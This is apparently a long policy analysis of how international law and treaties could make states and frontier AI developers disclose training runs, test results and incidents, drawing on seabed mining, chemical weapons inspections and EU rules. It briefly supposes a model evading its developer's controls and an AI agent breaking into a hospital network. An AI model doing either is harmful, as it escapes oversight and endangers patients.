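Proving that a state failed in its duty is easier than obtaining compensation. Under the general rules, a failure to regulate can be wrongful even if it causes no damage, but compensation requires what the Court called "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the failure and the loss. Suppose Australia argued that the United States should have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach sooner. Without evidence that someone exploited the weakness in the meantime, Australia could expect little more than a promise to regulate better.

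### Does international law already require states to regulate AI?

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a duty to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. It derives this duty from the right to life and the precautionary principle, which it considers a general principle of international law. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delay when the possible harm is serious or irreversible. The right to life requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them.

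Druzin and colleagues accept that scientists do not agree on the probability of extinction, and claim only that it is above zero and that the potential harm is immense. But almost any powerful technology carries some risk of disaster, so a duty triggered by mere possibility would be hard to limit. The judges who considered seabed mining in 2011 used a more workable standard, requiring precaution where there were "plausible indications of potential risks". Test results showing that a model evades its developer's controls would meet that standard better than a general fear of advanced AI.

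The legal status of the precautionary principle is also contested. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that its exact scope is still debated. A government could deny that it binds states outside the treaties that include it.

Arguments from the right to life are limited by geography, because human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's territory or under its jurisdiction. The United States clearly has duties to people on its own territory, and human extinction would kill them too, so the argument works for the most extreme risk. It is weaker for a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital in Peru, where the victims are outside American jurisdiction.

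In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights, and this rule may be more useful for such cases. The case was about mines in Albanian waters that had damaged British warships, so the rule is not limited to environmental harm. The word "knowingly" weakens the rule for AI, because a government could avoid collecting information about its developers and then claim ignorance. This is a good reason for a treaty to require governments to collect it.

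Even if existing law requires states to regulate AI, it does not specify a compute threshold or when and to whom incidents must be reported, so a treaty would still have to settle these details. The duty to prevent environmental harm includes notifying and consulting other states, but it would have to be extended by analogy to cover a training run.

### The seabed mining opinion

Deep-seabed mining is the closest precedent for supervising companies under a treaty. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, seabed minerals beyond any country's jurisdiction are the common heritage of mankind, and the International Seabed Authority manages them. A company that wants to mine them needs a contract with the Authority and the sponsorship of a state.

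In 2008 Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 10,000 people, sponsored an application by Nauru Ocean Resources. It then worried about what it would owe if the company caused damage. Nauru said that many developing countries had neither the money nor the technology for seabed mining and had to rely on foreign companies. It also said that a sponsor could lose "more than it actually has". Nauru proposed asking for legal advice, and in 2010 the Authority's council put three general questions to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). The 11 judges answered unanimously in ITLOS's *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011).

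The judges described sponsorship as a way to apply a treaty to companies, which the treaty does not bind directly. A company needs sponsorship from its state of nationality. If another state or its nationals effectively control the company, it needs that state's sponsorship too. States do not have to sponsor companies, but a state that does must make "best possible efforts" to ensure the company follows the rules.

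This is a due diligence duty, so a sponsoring state does not breach it every time the company breaks a rule. The standard rises with the risk, so exploring for minerals requires more supervision than prospecting, and extracting them requires more still. New scientific knowledge can also show that measures that were once adequate no longer are.

A sponsoring state needs laws, regulations and administrative measures, and a private contract with the company is not enough. The judges reasoned that outsiders may be unable to read the contract and that only the company could use it to hold the state to its obligations. The voluntary American testing framework of June 2026 would probably not be enough either, because the government cannot enforce participation.

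Sponsors also have direct duties, such as helping the Authority supervise mining, taking precautions and making sure victims can seek compensation.

On Nauru's main worry, the opinion was fairly reassuring. A sponsor pays only for damage that its own failure caused.

| Did the sponsor supervise properly? | Did the company break the rules and cause damage? | Who is liable under the Convention? |
|---|---|---|
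| Yes | Yes | The company only |
| No | Yes, because of the sponsor's failure | The company, and the state for its own failure |
| No | No damage | Nobody, though customary law may still treat the state's failure as wrongful |

In the first row's case, victims may get nothing if a well-supervised company causes damage and goes bankrupt, since the state does not have to cover what the company cannot pay. The judges suggested that states consider a trust fund for such cases. An AI agreement would have the same problem if a small developer caused a large loss abroad.

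### Sponsoring states "of convenience"

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) found that poorer states sponsoring seabed mining do not have lighter duties than richer ones. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea refers repeatedly to the needs of developing countries, but the judges found nothing in it that reduced their general responsibilities as sponsors. They added that equal treatment would stop companies in rich countries from setting up subsidiaries in poor ones to get weaker supervision. They feared the spread of sponsoring states "of convenience", a phrase that recalls the flags of convenience shipowners use when they register vessels in countries with undemanding rules.

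Firms can move legal ownership of a model to another country, which is a serious objection to dividing AI duties by national income. If an agreement let low-income states supervise their developers less strictly, a Californian developer could set up a Kenyan subsidiary, give it legal ownership of the next model and claim the lighter rules. Kenya might welcome the tax revenue, but the risk to other countries would not change.

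Basing the duties on where companies develop frontier AI avoids most of this problem, because Kenya would have the same duties as the United States if a company developed a large enough model there. But giving states with few specialists extra time to comply could reopen the loophole, so the extra time should end once a state has a frontier developer.

The opinion allowed for differences in capacity. The mining regulations required sponsors to take precautions "according to their capabilities", so ITLOS accepted that this duty could be stricter for developed countries. It said the relevant measure was the scientific knowledge and technical capability available to the particular state, which is more precise than the label "developing". The duty to follow best environmental practices had no such qualification, so it applied equally to all sponsors. Developing countries were also to receive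 training and preferential access to reserved mining areas. In Rajamani's terms, the core duty was the same for all states, one direct duty varied in how states had to carry it out, and poorer states received assistance.

The International Court of Justice was more flexible in 2025. It held that a state's capabilities are a key factor in deciding what due diligence requires, and that a state might not be at fault if it lacks the resources to obtain and use scientific information. The two opinions differ partly because every state emits greenhouse gases and cannot opt out of the duty to limit the harm, whereas a state chooses whether to sponsor a mining company.

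Hosting a frontier developer resembles sponsoring one, because the state could decide whether training goes ahead. A start-up can form without the government's permission, but training a frontier model takes months and a great deal of electricity, so a government could require a licence before a run crosses the threshold. A state that cannot supervise the run could refuse the licence or ask for help first. This supports giving all states that host frontier development the same duties, while allowing more flexibility in tasks that every state must perform, such as publishing an oversight report.

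Equal duties could discourage poorer countries from hosting developers, as Nauru feared they would in mining. Shared inspectors or technical assistance would reduce that risk without lowering the standard.

Companies can also turn to a state outside a treaty, even when all the treaty's members have equal duties. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, now owns Nauru Ocean Resources. In April 2025, its American subsidiary applied to the US government for permission to mine the international seabed. The United States has never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and issues such permits under its own law.

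### One developer in three countries

A company might have its headquarters in the United States, train its models in a data centre in the UAE and sell them to users in France. Each government would have some authority over the company, but none would have access to everything.

| Country | Link to the developer | What its government could obtain | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Headquarters and staff | Test results, plans and internal incident records | Needs a binding law that survives constitutional challenge |
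| UAE | Data centre | Electricity use, chip numbers and access records | May be unable to read or interpret the developer's files |
| France | Users | Whatever EU law requires of companies selling there | Has less leverage over models the company never sells |

An agreement that counted compute by location could miss a large training run. If a company trained a model using 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the UAE and the same amount in an American data centre, the total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would exceed an illustrative threshold of 10²⁶, but neither site would exceed it alone. The agreement should therefore add up all the compute that a corporate group uses for one model.

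Suppose a US company's AI agent, running in a data centre in the UAE, breaks into a French hospital's network. If the treaty covered companies under a state's "jurisdiction or control", both the United States and the UAE could have to notify France, and each might wait for the other. The treaty could instead require the state where the company makes its main decisions to report the incident, because the people who understand the system are usually there. The host state, here the UAE, would preserve the data centre's records and notify France itself if it learned of the breach first.

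If an American parent controls the Emirati subsidiary that owns the model, the seabed rule would require both states to sponsor the subsidiary. ITLOS also held that several sponsors are normally jointly and severally liable, so a victim can claim the full amount from any of them. Such a rule would give both governments a reason to make sure one of them reported.

National laws can also conflict. A 2018 US law lets American authorities demand data that American technology providers control, even when it is stored abroad. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. A developer with headquarters in one country and servers in the other could be unable to obey both laws. An AI agreement would need to name the authority that receives each report and oblige the other parties to let the developer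 send it.

If the United States stayed outside the agreement, the UAE would be the only party with direct control over the training. It could still make disclosure a condition of using the data centre, although the company might then train elsewhere.

### Four ways to reach a developer

| Route | Who enforces it? | Does it work if the home state has not joined? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
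| National law | The developer's home government | No | The government may not want to act |
| Market access | The government where the developer sells | Yes, if the market is large | Small countries have little leverage |
| Voluntary pledge | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Yes | The developer can reinterpret or abandon it |
| Direct treaty duty | National courts or an international body | Only through other members | Few precedents, and states must still agree |

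National law gives the fullest access to staff and records. Ball proposes a national scheme in which developers opt in to oversight by government-authorised private bodies and, in return, are protected from lawsuits when customers misuse their models. These bodies could assess a company's internal processes as well as its models. But a government could not promise other states full disclosure if its developers were free to stay out. Foreign victims might also object that the legal protection made it harder to sue in American courts.

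Market access does not depend on the home government. The EU requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative there, so the Commission has someone to contact and send documents to.

### The EU's fines and information requests

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

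The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. A developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion takes in that much in less than half an hour.

Even the European fine might not always deter a developer. Suppose hiding a problem saves it €200 million, and the Commission has a one-in-four chance of finding out. The expected fine is at most €150 million (0.25 × €600 million), so hiding the problem would pay. The chance of detection would have to exceed one in three for the maximum fine to outweigh the saving. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market, which could cost the developer far more. If a fifth of its turnover came from Europe, losing those sales would cost it €4 billion a year.

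The Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and other information, and it can fine one that refuses or gives false, incomplete or misleading answers. It can also demand access to a model to test it. A request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. The Commission doesn't have to announce its requests, and there seems to be no public count of those sent since August 2026, so a lack of news is weak evidence that it has sent none. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the rules.

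Under the Paris Agreement, a government cannot be fined for failing to disclose information. Such a fine would also fall on taxpayers. One advantage of converting a treaty duty into national law is that a developer can be fined instead, so the penalty falls on the company that made the decision.

### Voluntary pledges

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They included developers from the United States, China, South Korea, France and the UAE, a wider range than any binding AI law has reached. The companies promised to publish risk frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Later in 2025, METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks, so at least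 eight of the 20 had not published one.

The companies also promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments. In March 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public without a safety report, and published one only weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise. Google said it was meeting its commitments, and no authority had the power to decide who was right.

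The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has a narrower membership. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump described it as "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. An auditor might find problems that a company would miss, but these three measures do not by themselves give Australia or Kenya any information.

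Pledges can still have legal effects. If a company publishes a safety promise and breaks it, American consumer protection authorities may be able to treat the promise as deceptive. Legislators can also turn a pledge into law, as California did when it required large developers to publish the kind of framework many had promised in Seoul. But a state could not rely on pledges alone to meet a due diligence duty like the one in the seabed opinion, because pledges are weaker than the contracts the judges found inadequate.

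### Duties placed directly on companies

Some treaties give companies duties of their own. Under the international convention on oil pollution from ships, a tanker's owner is liable for a spill and must carry insurance. Victims sue in national courts, and member states refuse entry to tankers without a certificate of insurance. An AI treaty could similarly make developers liable for failing to report an incident and let affected states sue them.

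The seabed system goes further, because mining companies sign contracts with the International Seabed Authority and can appear before the Seabed Disputes Chamber. The Authority can require these contracts because a company needs its permission to mine under the Convention. An AI developer needs chips, electricity and customers, and no international body controls any of them. States would have to create the equivalent of a mining licence, for example by agreeing that their data centres would run only models whose developers had signed a disclosure contract.

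## How could proprietary information be disclosed without being given away?

A developer that signed a disclosure contract would want to know who else might see its information. Emissions reports rarely raise this problem, because a factory's carbon dioxide emissions reveal little about how it works. But if a country has only one producer of some chemical, the reported emissions could reveal that producer's output, so the inventory rules let the government mark the figure as confidential and include it in a larger total.

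For frontier AI, such exceptions would be common. Maienza's *Trade secrets in the AI era* points out that a system's competitive edge often lies in how the developer trained it, not in the source code. A rival that learned which data and methods worked could skip months of failed experiments. A finished model is also easy to carry away. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of the UAE's Falcon 180B would fit on a portable drive, at about 360 gigabytes.

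### Who would gain from seeing it

The table gives a rough judgement of how much different outsiders would gain from each kind of information and of who could receive it without much risk.

| Information | Competitors | Rival states | Attackers | Possible recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date and compute of a training run | Some | Some | Little | Every party to the agreement |
| Training data and methods | Much | Much | Little | Inspectors, on the developer's premises |
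| Detailed tests of dangerous capabilities | Some | Much | Much | A few safety institutes |
| Unfixed flaws in a model's safeguards | Little | Some | Much | The people who can fix them |
| Model weights | Much | Much | Much | Nobody outside the developer |

When a competitor learns a trade secret, the developer loses money but the public may benefit, such as when the secret is a safer way to train models. When an attacker learns of an unfixed flaw, the public is harmed too. Governments therefore have more reason to accept secrecy on security grounds than on commercial grounds, which gives developers a reason to present an embarrassing test result as a security risk. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), trade-secrecy claims already make the EU's AI Act harder to enforce.

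Commercial secrets in AI also lose their value quickly. A training method that gives one company an advantage this year may be common knowledge in two years, so an agreement could set an expiry date for commercial confidentiality. Instructions for making a weapon would need protection for much longer.

### What trade-secret law lets a regulator demand

Members of the World Trade Organization must protect trade secrets under Article 39 of its intellectual property agreement, known as TRIPS. In the Japan Patent Office's *TRIPS Agreement*, the article sets three tests for a trade secret:

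- People who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot easily get it.
- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- Its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

An unpublished method for filtering training data would probably pass all three. The size of a training run would fail the first if the company had announced it in a press release.

Article 39 protects owners of confidential information against dishonest commercial practices, such as a rival persuading an employee to break a confidentiality agreement. It does not stop a government from demanding the information. But if regulators require unpublished test data before approving a new medicine or farm chemical, they must protect the data from unfair commercial use. They may disclose the data only if this is necessary to protect the public or if they have taken steps to prevent such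 use. An AI agreement could apply the same rule to the results of model tests.

In the United States, much depends on what the government promised when it collected the information. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled on pesticide data that Monsanto, a chemical company, had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. It held that disclosing data submitted under a legal guarantee of confidentiality could amount to taking the company's property, for which the government would owe compensation. Monsanto had no such claim over data submitted without a guarantee. The government would therefore be safer telling developers in advance, by law, which foreign governments would see their reports than promising secrecy and making exceptions later.

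Regulators who apply the EU's AI Act can obtain trade secrets and confidential business information, but according to *Recital 167* they must protect them. Under *Article 74*, national authorities can access the source code of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, only if they need it to check compliance and have found that testing and the developer's documents are not enough. Under *Article 92*, the European Commission can demand access to general-purpose models, including their source code.

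Article 78 of the AI Act also allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed an arrangement guaranteeing adequate protection. Regulators in Australia or Kenya could in principle see parts of an American developer's model report this way, without the United States joining a treaty.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets developers redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the redacted material for five years. The confidential summaries of risks from internal use are exempt from the state's public records law. But developers do not have to file the unredacted documents with anyone, so an official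 who doubted a redaction would have to get the original from the developer and could not easily tell whether someone had changed it.

A digital fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, would easily solve that problem. A standard program turns a document of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct a long report from its string. If the developer filed the string on the day it published the redacted version, an official who later saw the original could check that it hadn't been changed since.

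### How the chemical weapons treaty protects factories' secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers chemicals that have both military and ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make mustard gas and some inks. Chemical companies accepted inspections but wanted to keep their recipes secret, and the American industry association helped negotiators design the rules.

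The process starts with companies submitting declarations to their own government, which reports to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, figures for the past year are due within 90 days of its end. Plans for the coming year are due at least 90 days before it starts for the most dangerous chemicals, and at least 60 days before for other chemicals that require advance plans.

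The duties then depend on the type and amount of chemical. The treaty has three lists, called schedules, and a fourth category for other organic chemicals. The thresholds below are annual amounts. Those for Schedule 2 apply to thiodiglycol, and a few chemicals on that list that are more toxic have much lower thresholds. The inspection counts come from OPCW (2025).

| Class | Example | Declare above | Inspection possible above | Inspections in 2024 | Inspector-days per inspection |
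|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin | 100 grams for research or medicine | Any declared facility | 11 | 21 |
| Schedule 2: some legitimate uses | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 42 | 18 |
| Schedule 3: large-scale commercial uses | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 10 | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Methanol | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 137 | 8 |

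For most of these chemicals, a factory can be large enough that it must be declared but too small to be inspected. An AI agreement could copy this by requiring notice of training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP but allowing inspections only above, say, 10²⁷, so that smaller developers would have only a little paperwork.

Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, the organisation may require only the minimum information it needs. A government can designate anything it submits as confidential, and staff see it only if their work requires it. Documents needed only to inspect one factory, such as plans and photographs, can stay locked up there. Inspectors may not record information unrelated to the treaty that they notice by chance, and their reports contain only facts relevant to compliance.

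Inspectors also sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. If an inspector leaks a secret, the director-general can discipline them and, in a serious case, waive their immunity so that a court can hear the matter. But the OPCW itself is not liable, so a company that lost a valuable recipe might have no one to sue who could cover the loss.

During a visit, the government can use managed access, or inspection under agreed limits, to let inspectors check compliance without seeing unrelated secrets. The government can cover equipment, log off computers, remove sensitive papers or let inspectors choose a few rooms at random. Inspectors can set their instruments to show only whether a listed chemical is present, which hides the rest of the recipe. A government that restricts access must still demonstrate compliance, so if it closes a room, it must offer another way to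 answer the inspectors' concern. In a data centre, the operator could cover screens that show training methods but let inspectors count the chips and read the electricity records.

### The inspection record and its gaps

The OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries by the end of August 2025, according to its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), so managed access is practical on a large scale. But the annual number of inspections has fallen from a planned 241 before the pandemic to 200, and many declared sites go years without a visit.

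Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, routine inspections check declared sites. If a government suspects another of hiding something, it can request a challenge inspection anywhere in that country at short notice. The accused government cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can block the request. No government has ever used this tool, the treaty's strongest, because an accusation would strain diplomatic relations and an inspection that found nothing would help clear a guilty state.

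Declarations can be incomplete, as Syria's case shows. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up more than 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, and by January 2016 inspectors had verified the destruction of everything it had declared. But they could never confirm that the declaration was complete, and OPCW investigators found that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons after joining. The OPCW concluded that the former government had continually tried to mislead it about a secret programme.

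American law limits inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention lets inspectors send samples to approved laboratories in other countries, but *22 U.S.C. § 6724* forbids sending any sample collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad. Other governments therefore have to trust an analysis done on American soil. Another section lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives an accused state no right to refuse a challenge inspection. Congress could attach similar conditions to an AI agreement, and China could then demand the same.

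Sampling also took years to become part of ordinary industry inspections. The OPCW began an 18-month trial at Schedule 2 sites in July 2006, nine years after the convention took effect, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006). If an AI agreement took as long to introduce model testing, its negotiated methods would be obsolete before anyone used them.

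### Summaries with restricted annexes

The simplest option for AI is to publish a summary and send the details to a few recipients. Signatories of the EU's code already do this with their model reports, publishing a shorter version where needed to manage the risks.

A summary that says only that a model passed its safety tests would be of little use. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that small changes to a test's prompts can significantly change the result. It also describes Luca Righetti's argument that a model that cannot answer questions about dangerous biology is probably safe in that respect, but that answering them does not prove a model could help a beginner make a weapon. The summary should therefore explain what testers asked the model to do and whether its safeguards were on, while the annex could hold the questions and answers.

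Annexes need secure storage. In 2018 Dutch officials caught four Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. A secretariat that held secrets from every frontier developer would be an even more attractive target. Companies' own security is also weak. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reported that no AI company met the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. The most sensitive annexes would be safer if they stayed where they are and readers came to them.

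### Inspection on the developer's premises

Lawyers have already inspected a frontier developer's secrets this way. In a 2024 copyright case, OpenAI agreed to let authors' lawyers examine its training data at its San Francisco office, on a secure computer without internet access. The lawyers had to sign confidentiality agreements and could take notes but not copy the data.

In a separate case, OpenAI gave the *New York Times* two virtual machines for searching the data. The newspaper's lawyers said OpenAI's engineers erased the search results on one of them in November 2024, probably by accident. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever was right, inspectors should control the computers that hold their own work.

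Government testers usually work remotely. Before some recent releases, the British and American safety institutes tested models through access that the developers gave them voluntarily. Remote testing protects the weights, which never leave the company's servers, but testers cannot always tell whether they are testing the model the company will release.

### Evaluators inside companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for a long period instead of visiting. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators of this kind in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to accepting them whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. It is too early to judge the results.

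The arrangement is much older in other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed its own inspectors at nuclear power plants and limited how long each can stay at one site, so that they do not become too close to the people they inspect.

The British experience with Huawei is closer to AI. In 2010 the Chinese company opened a centre in Banbury, England, where security-cleared staff examined its equipment for British telephone networks. Huawei paid for the centre, and from 2014 a board led by a British intelligence official oversaw it. In 2019 the board said it could give only limited assurance about the equipment, partly because the staff could not confirm that the source code they had examined was the code running in the networks. Embedded AI evaluators would similarly need proof that the model they studied was the one in use, as well as access to internal models.

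Evaluators would also need freedom to report their findings. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI shared sensitive information about the model but required its communications and legal staff to approve METR's public report. A developer has good reason to check a report for trade secrets, but a right to approve it could also let the company remove unfavorable findings. An agreement could limit the review to named categories of secret, set a short deadline for it, and let the evaluators send the full report to the home government.

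### Proofs that do not reveal the model

Some checks can be done without anyone seeing the model. Belfield describes a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip busy with an undeclared training run will not answer in time. The auditor learns whether each chip is in use but not what it is calculating.

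Suppose a company tells an auditor that 10,000 chips are idle but is secretly using 500 of them, or 5 per cent. If the auditor checks 60 chips at random, the probability that all of them are idle is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent. The check would therefore expose the company about 95 per cent of the time, as long as a busy chip could not pass as idle. It would not find chips the auditor does not know about.

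A zero-knowledge proof can reveal more about the calculation itself. It is a mathematical procedure that convinces someone a statement is true without revealing why. A developer could use one to prove that a particular model produced a particular answer while keeping the weights secret. In 2024 researchers reported a system called zkLLM that could do this for a model with 13 billion parameters, but proving one run took up to 15 minutes. Training a frontier model takes far more computation, so proving a whole training run this way is still impractical.

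Secure hardware is faster. Nvidia's H100 chips can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read, and produce a signed statement of what ran there. This can hide a tester's questions from the developer and the developer's weights from the tester. OpenMined, a non-profit, has tried this with Anthropic and the British safety institute, but the model was GPT-2, a small one that has been public since 2019.

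The weakness of secure hardware is that a data centre's owner can tamper with it. In October 2025 academic researchers showed that they could extract secret keys from such hardware by connecting a device that cost less than $1,000 to the computer's memory. An agreement that relied on secure hardware would still need seals, cameras or visits.

### Can other states trust a report they cannot read?

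If the details stay in a secure room at an American company, a Chinese official could reasonably object that China cannot verify an American report about them, and an American official could object to a Chinese report for the same reason. Governments could also use the confidentiality that protects companies to hide their own violations.

The chemical treaty deals with this partly by giving governments information that is withheld from the public. Under its confidentiality annex, every party routinely receives the others' declarations and general reports on the results of inspections. The OPCW's public reports still refer to one of the eight countries that declared chemical weapons only as "a State Party", because its government asked for the name to be "highly protected". Inspectors nevertheless verified that its weapons were destroyed. Many news reports have identified the country as South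 Korea.

International inspection works best for narrow claims. Inspectors from several countries could confirm that a training run used less than 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP by checking chip numbers, running times and electricity records, without learning how the model works. They would find it harder to confirm that a model cannot help someone build a weapon, because the reliability of that finding depends on how well they tested the model. China would also want its own experts to take part in inspections, and the United States would suspect those experts of spying.

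The Chemical Weapons Convention allows governments to reject individual inspectors in advance. If the United States rejected every Chinese evaluator and China rejected every American, they could still agree on evaluators from countries such as Singapore or Switzerland. But few people outside the leading companies and safety institutes can test a frontier model well, and some of those who can may hope to work for the companies later. Inspections would also cover only declared models, so other states would have to look for undeclared ones from outside, using evidence such as purchases of chips and electricity.

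## What would make frontier states accept and keep heavier duties?

International inspectors can go only where governments let them in, and the two governments with the heaviest duties, the United States and China, could most easily refuse. Without those two countries, a disclosure treaty would miss most frontier development.

A state whose participation is essential can also demand concessions for joining. The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after Annex I countries with at least 55 per cent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. The United States had produced 36 per cent and Russia 17 per cent, so once the United States refused, the Protocol could not take effect without Russia. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin promised to speed up ratification, which Russia completed that November.

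### Self-enforcing agreements

No world government can make states keep a treaty, so the economist Scott Barrett studied when they would choose to keep one. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he calls an agreement self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In his models, a treaty could keep many members only when it achieved little more than they would have achieved without it, because when cooperation is worth a lot, each country also gains a lot by letting the others do the work.

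Suppose two rival frontier states, A and B, consider a treaty that would require each to publish notices of its training runs and summaries of its safety tests. The numbers are invented. Each state gains 4 from the other's reports, because it can prepare for what the other is developing, and loses 3 by publishing its own. In the last column, the treaty also gives each member a benefit worth 4 that outsiders do not get, such as access to other countries' markets. The first number in each pair is A's result and the second is B's.

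| A's choice | B's choice | No extra benefit | Extra benefit for members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins | Joins | 1, 1 | 5, 5 |
| Joins | Stays out | −3, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Stays out | Joins | 4, −3 | 4, 1 |
| Stays out | Stays out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without the extra benefit, A does better by staying out of the treaty, whatever B does. If B joins, A gets 1 by joining and 4 by staying out. If B stays out, A gets −3 by joining and 0 by staying out. B faces the same choice, so neither joins and each gets 0, although each would get 1 if both joined.

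With the extra benefit, A gets 5 instead of 4 by joining if B joins, and 1 instead of 0 if B does not. Joining is better in both cases, and neither state has a reason to leave later. The benefit has to be worth more than the 3 a state loses by disclosing, so heavier duties need larger benefits.

Some benefits, such as a shared programme of safety tests, exist only if both states join. If the extra 4 depended on both joining, A would get 5 by joining alongside B but −3 by joining alone, so each state might wait for the other. A treaty can remove the risk of joining alone by taking effect only once both have ratified it.

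The example treats the two states as equals, which makes the treaty look easier to accept than it may be. A state that leads in AI might value its rival's reports at only 2. It would then lose 1 even if both joined (2 − 3), so it would need an extra benefit to break even.

### Information that only members receive

The easiest extra benefit to offer is access to the reports. If only members received them in the example, an outsider would get 0 instead of 4. If B had joined, A would then get 1 by joining and 0 by staying out, so neither state would need a further reward.

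But members could not reasonably keep all the information to themselves. If they withheld a warning about a flaw in hospital software, patients in other countries could be hurt, and attackers could use those countries' computers against the members. Members could share training notices and test summaries only with each other, but send incident warnings to every affected state. Risk frameworks are already public, so access to them would not give states a reason to join.

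### Market access, chips and tariffs

Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues propose a stronger inducement in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Under jurisdictional certification, an international organisation would check whether a state's AI laws and regulators met minimum standards. It would certify the state, not individual companies or models. Member states would ban imports of goods that depend on AI from uncertified states and stop exporting specialised chips to them.

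Aviation has a similar system. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration decided that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States, but even the safest could not add new ones until September 2023. Airlines therefore had a commercial reason to want a better regulator.

American AI developers have a lot to lose abroad. The White House's science and technology director said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that over three quarters of the billion people using leading American AI platforms were outside the United States. Many probably use free versions, so the foreign share of revenue may be smaller. If foreign sales depended on certification, developers might lobby for the federal disclosure law that the United States would need to meet its treaty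 duties.

A ban would be hard to enforce, since a car designed with an uncertified AI model looks like any other car. It would also hurt the countries that imposed it. A government whose hospitals and offices depend on American AI might not cut them off, and the US government would know this.

Chips give more leverage over China than over the United States. When officials from the two countries met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side quickly turned the conversation to American export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Only Washington could make an attractive offer on chips, because the Dutch and Taiwanese suppliers rely on American technology and largely follow American export rules. President Trump seems unlikely to make one. On 20 November 2026 he said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would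 accept selling none, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Such an offer may also be losing value. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Chinese buyers have placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they can get under licence. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators argue further restrictions would only push their companies towards self-sufficiency.

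Members could also put tariffs on ordinary trade with states that stay outside the agreement. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed that countries with a minimum carbon price put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries without one. In his model of 15 regions, no large club lasted without the tariff. A tariff of a few per cent brought in most regions when the carbon price was $25 a tonne, but far fewer joined at $100.

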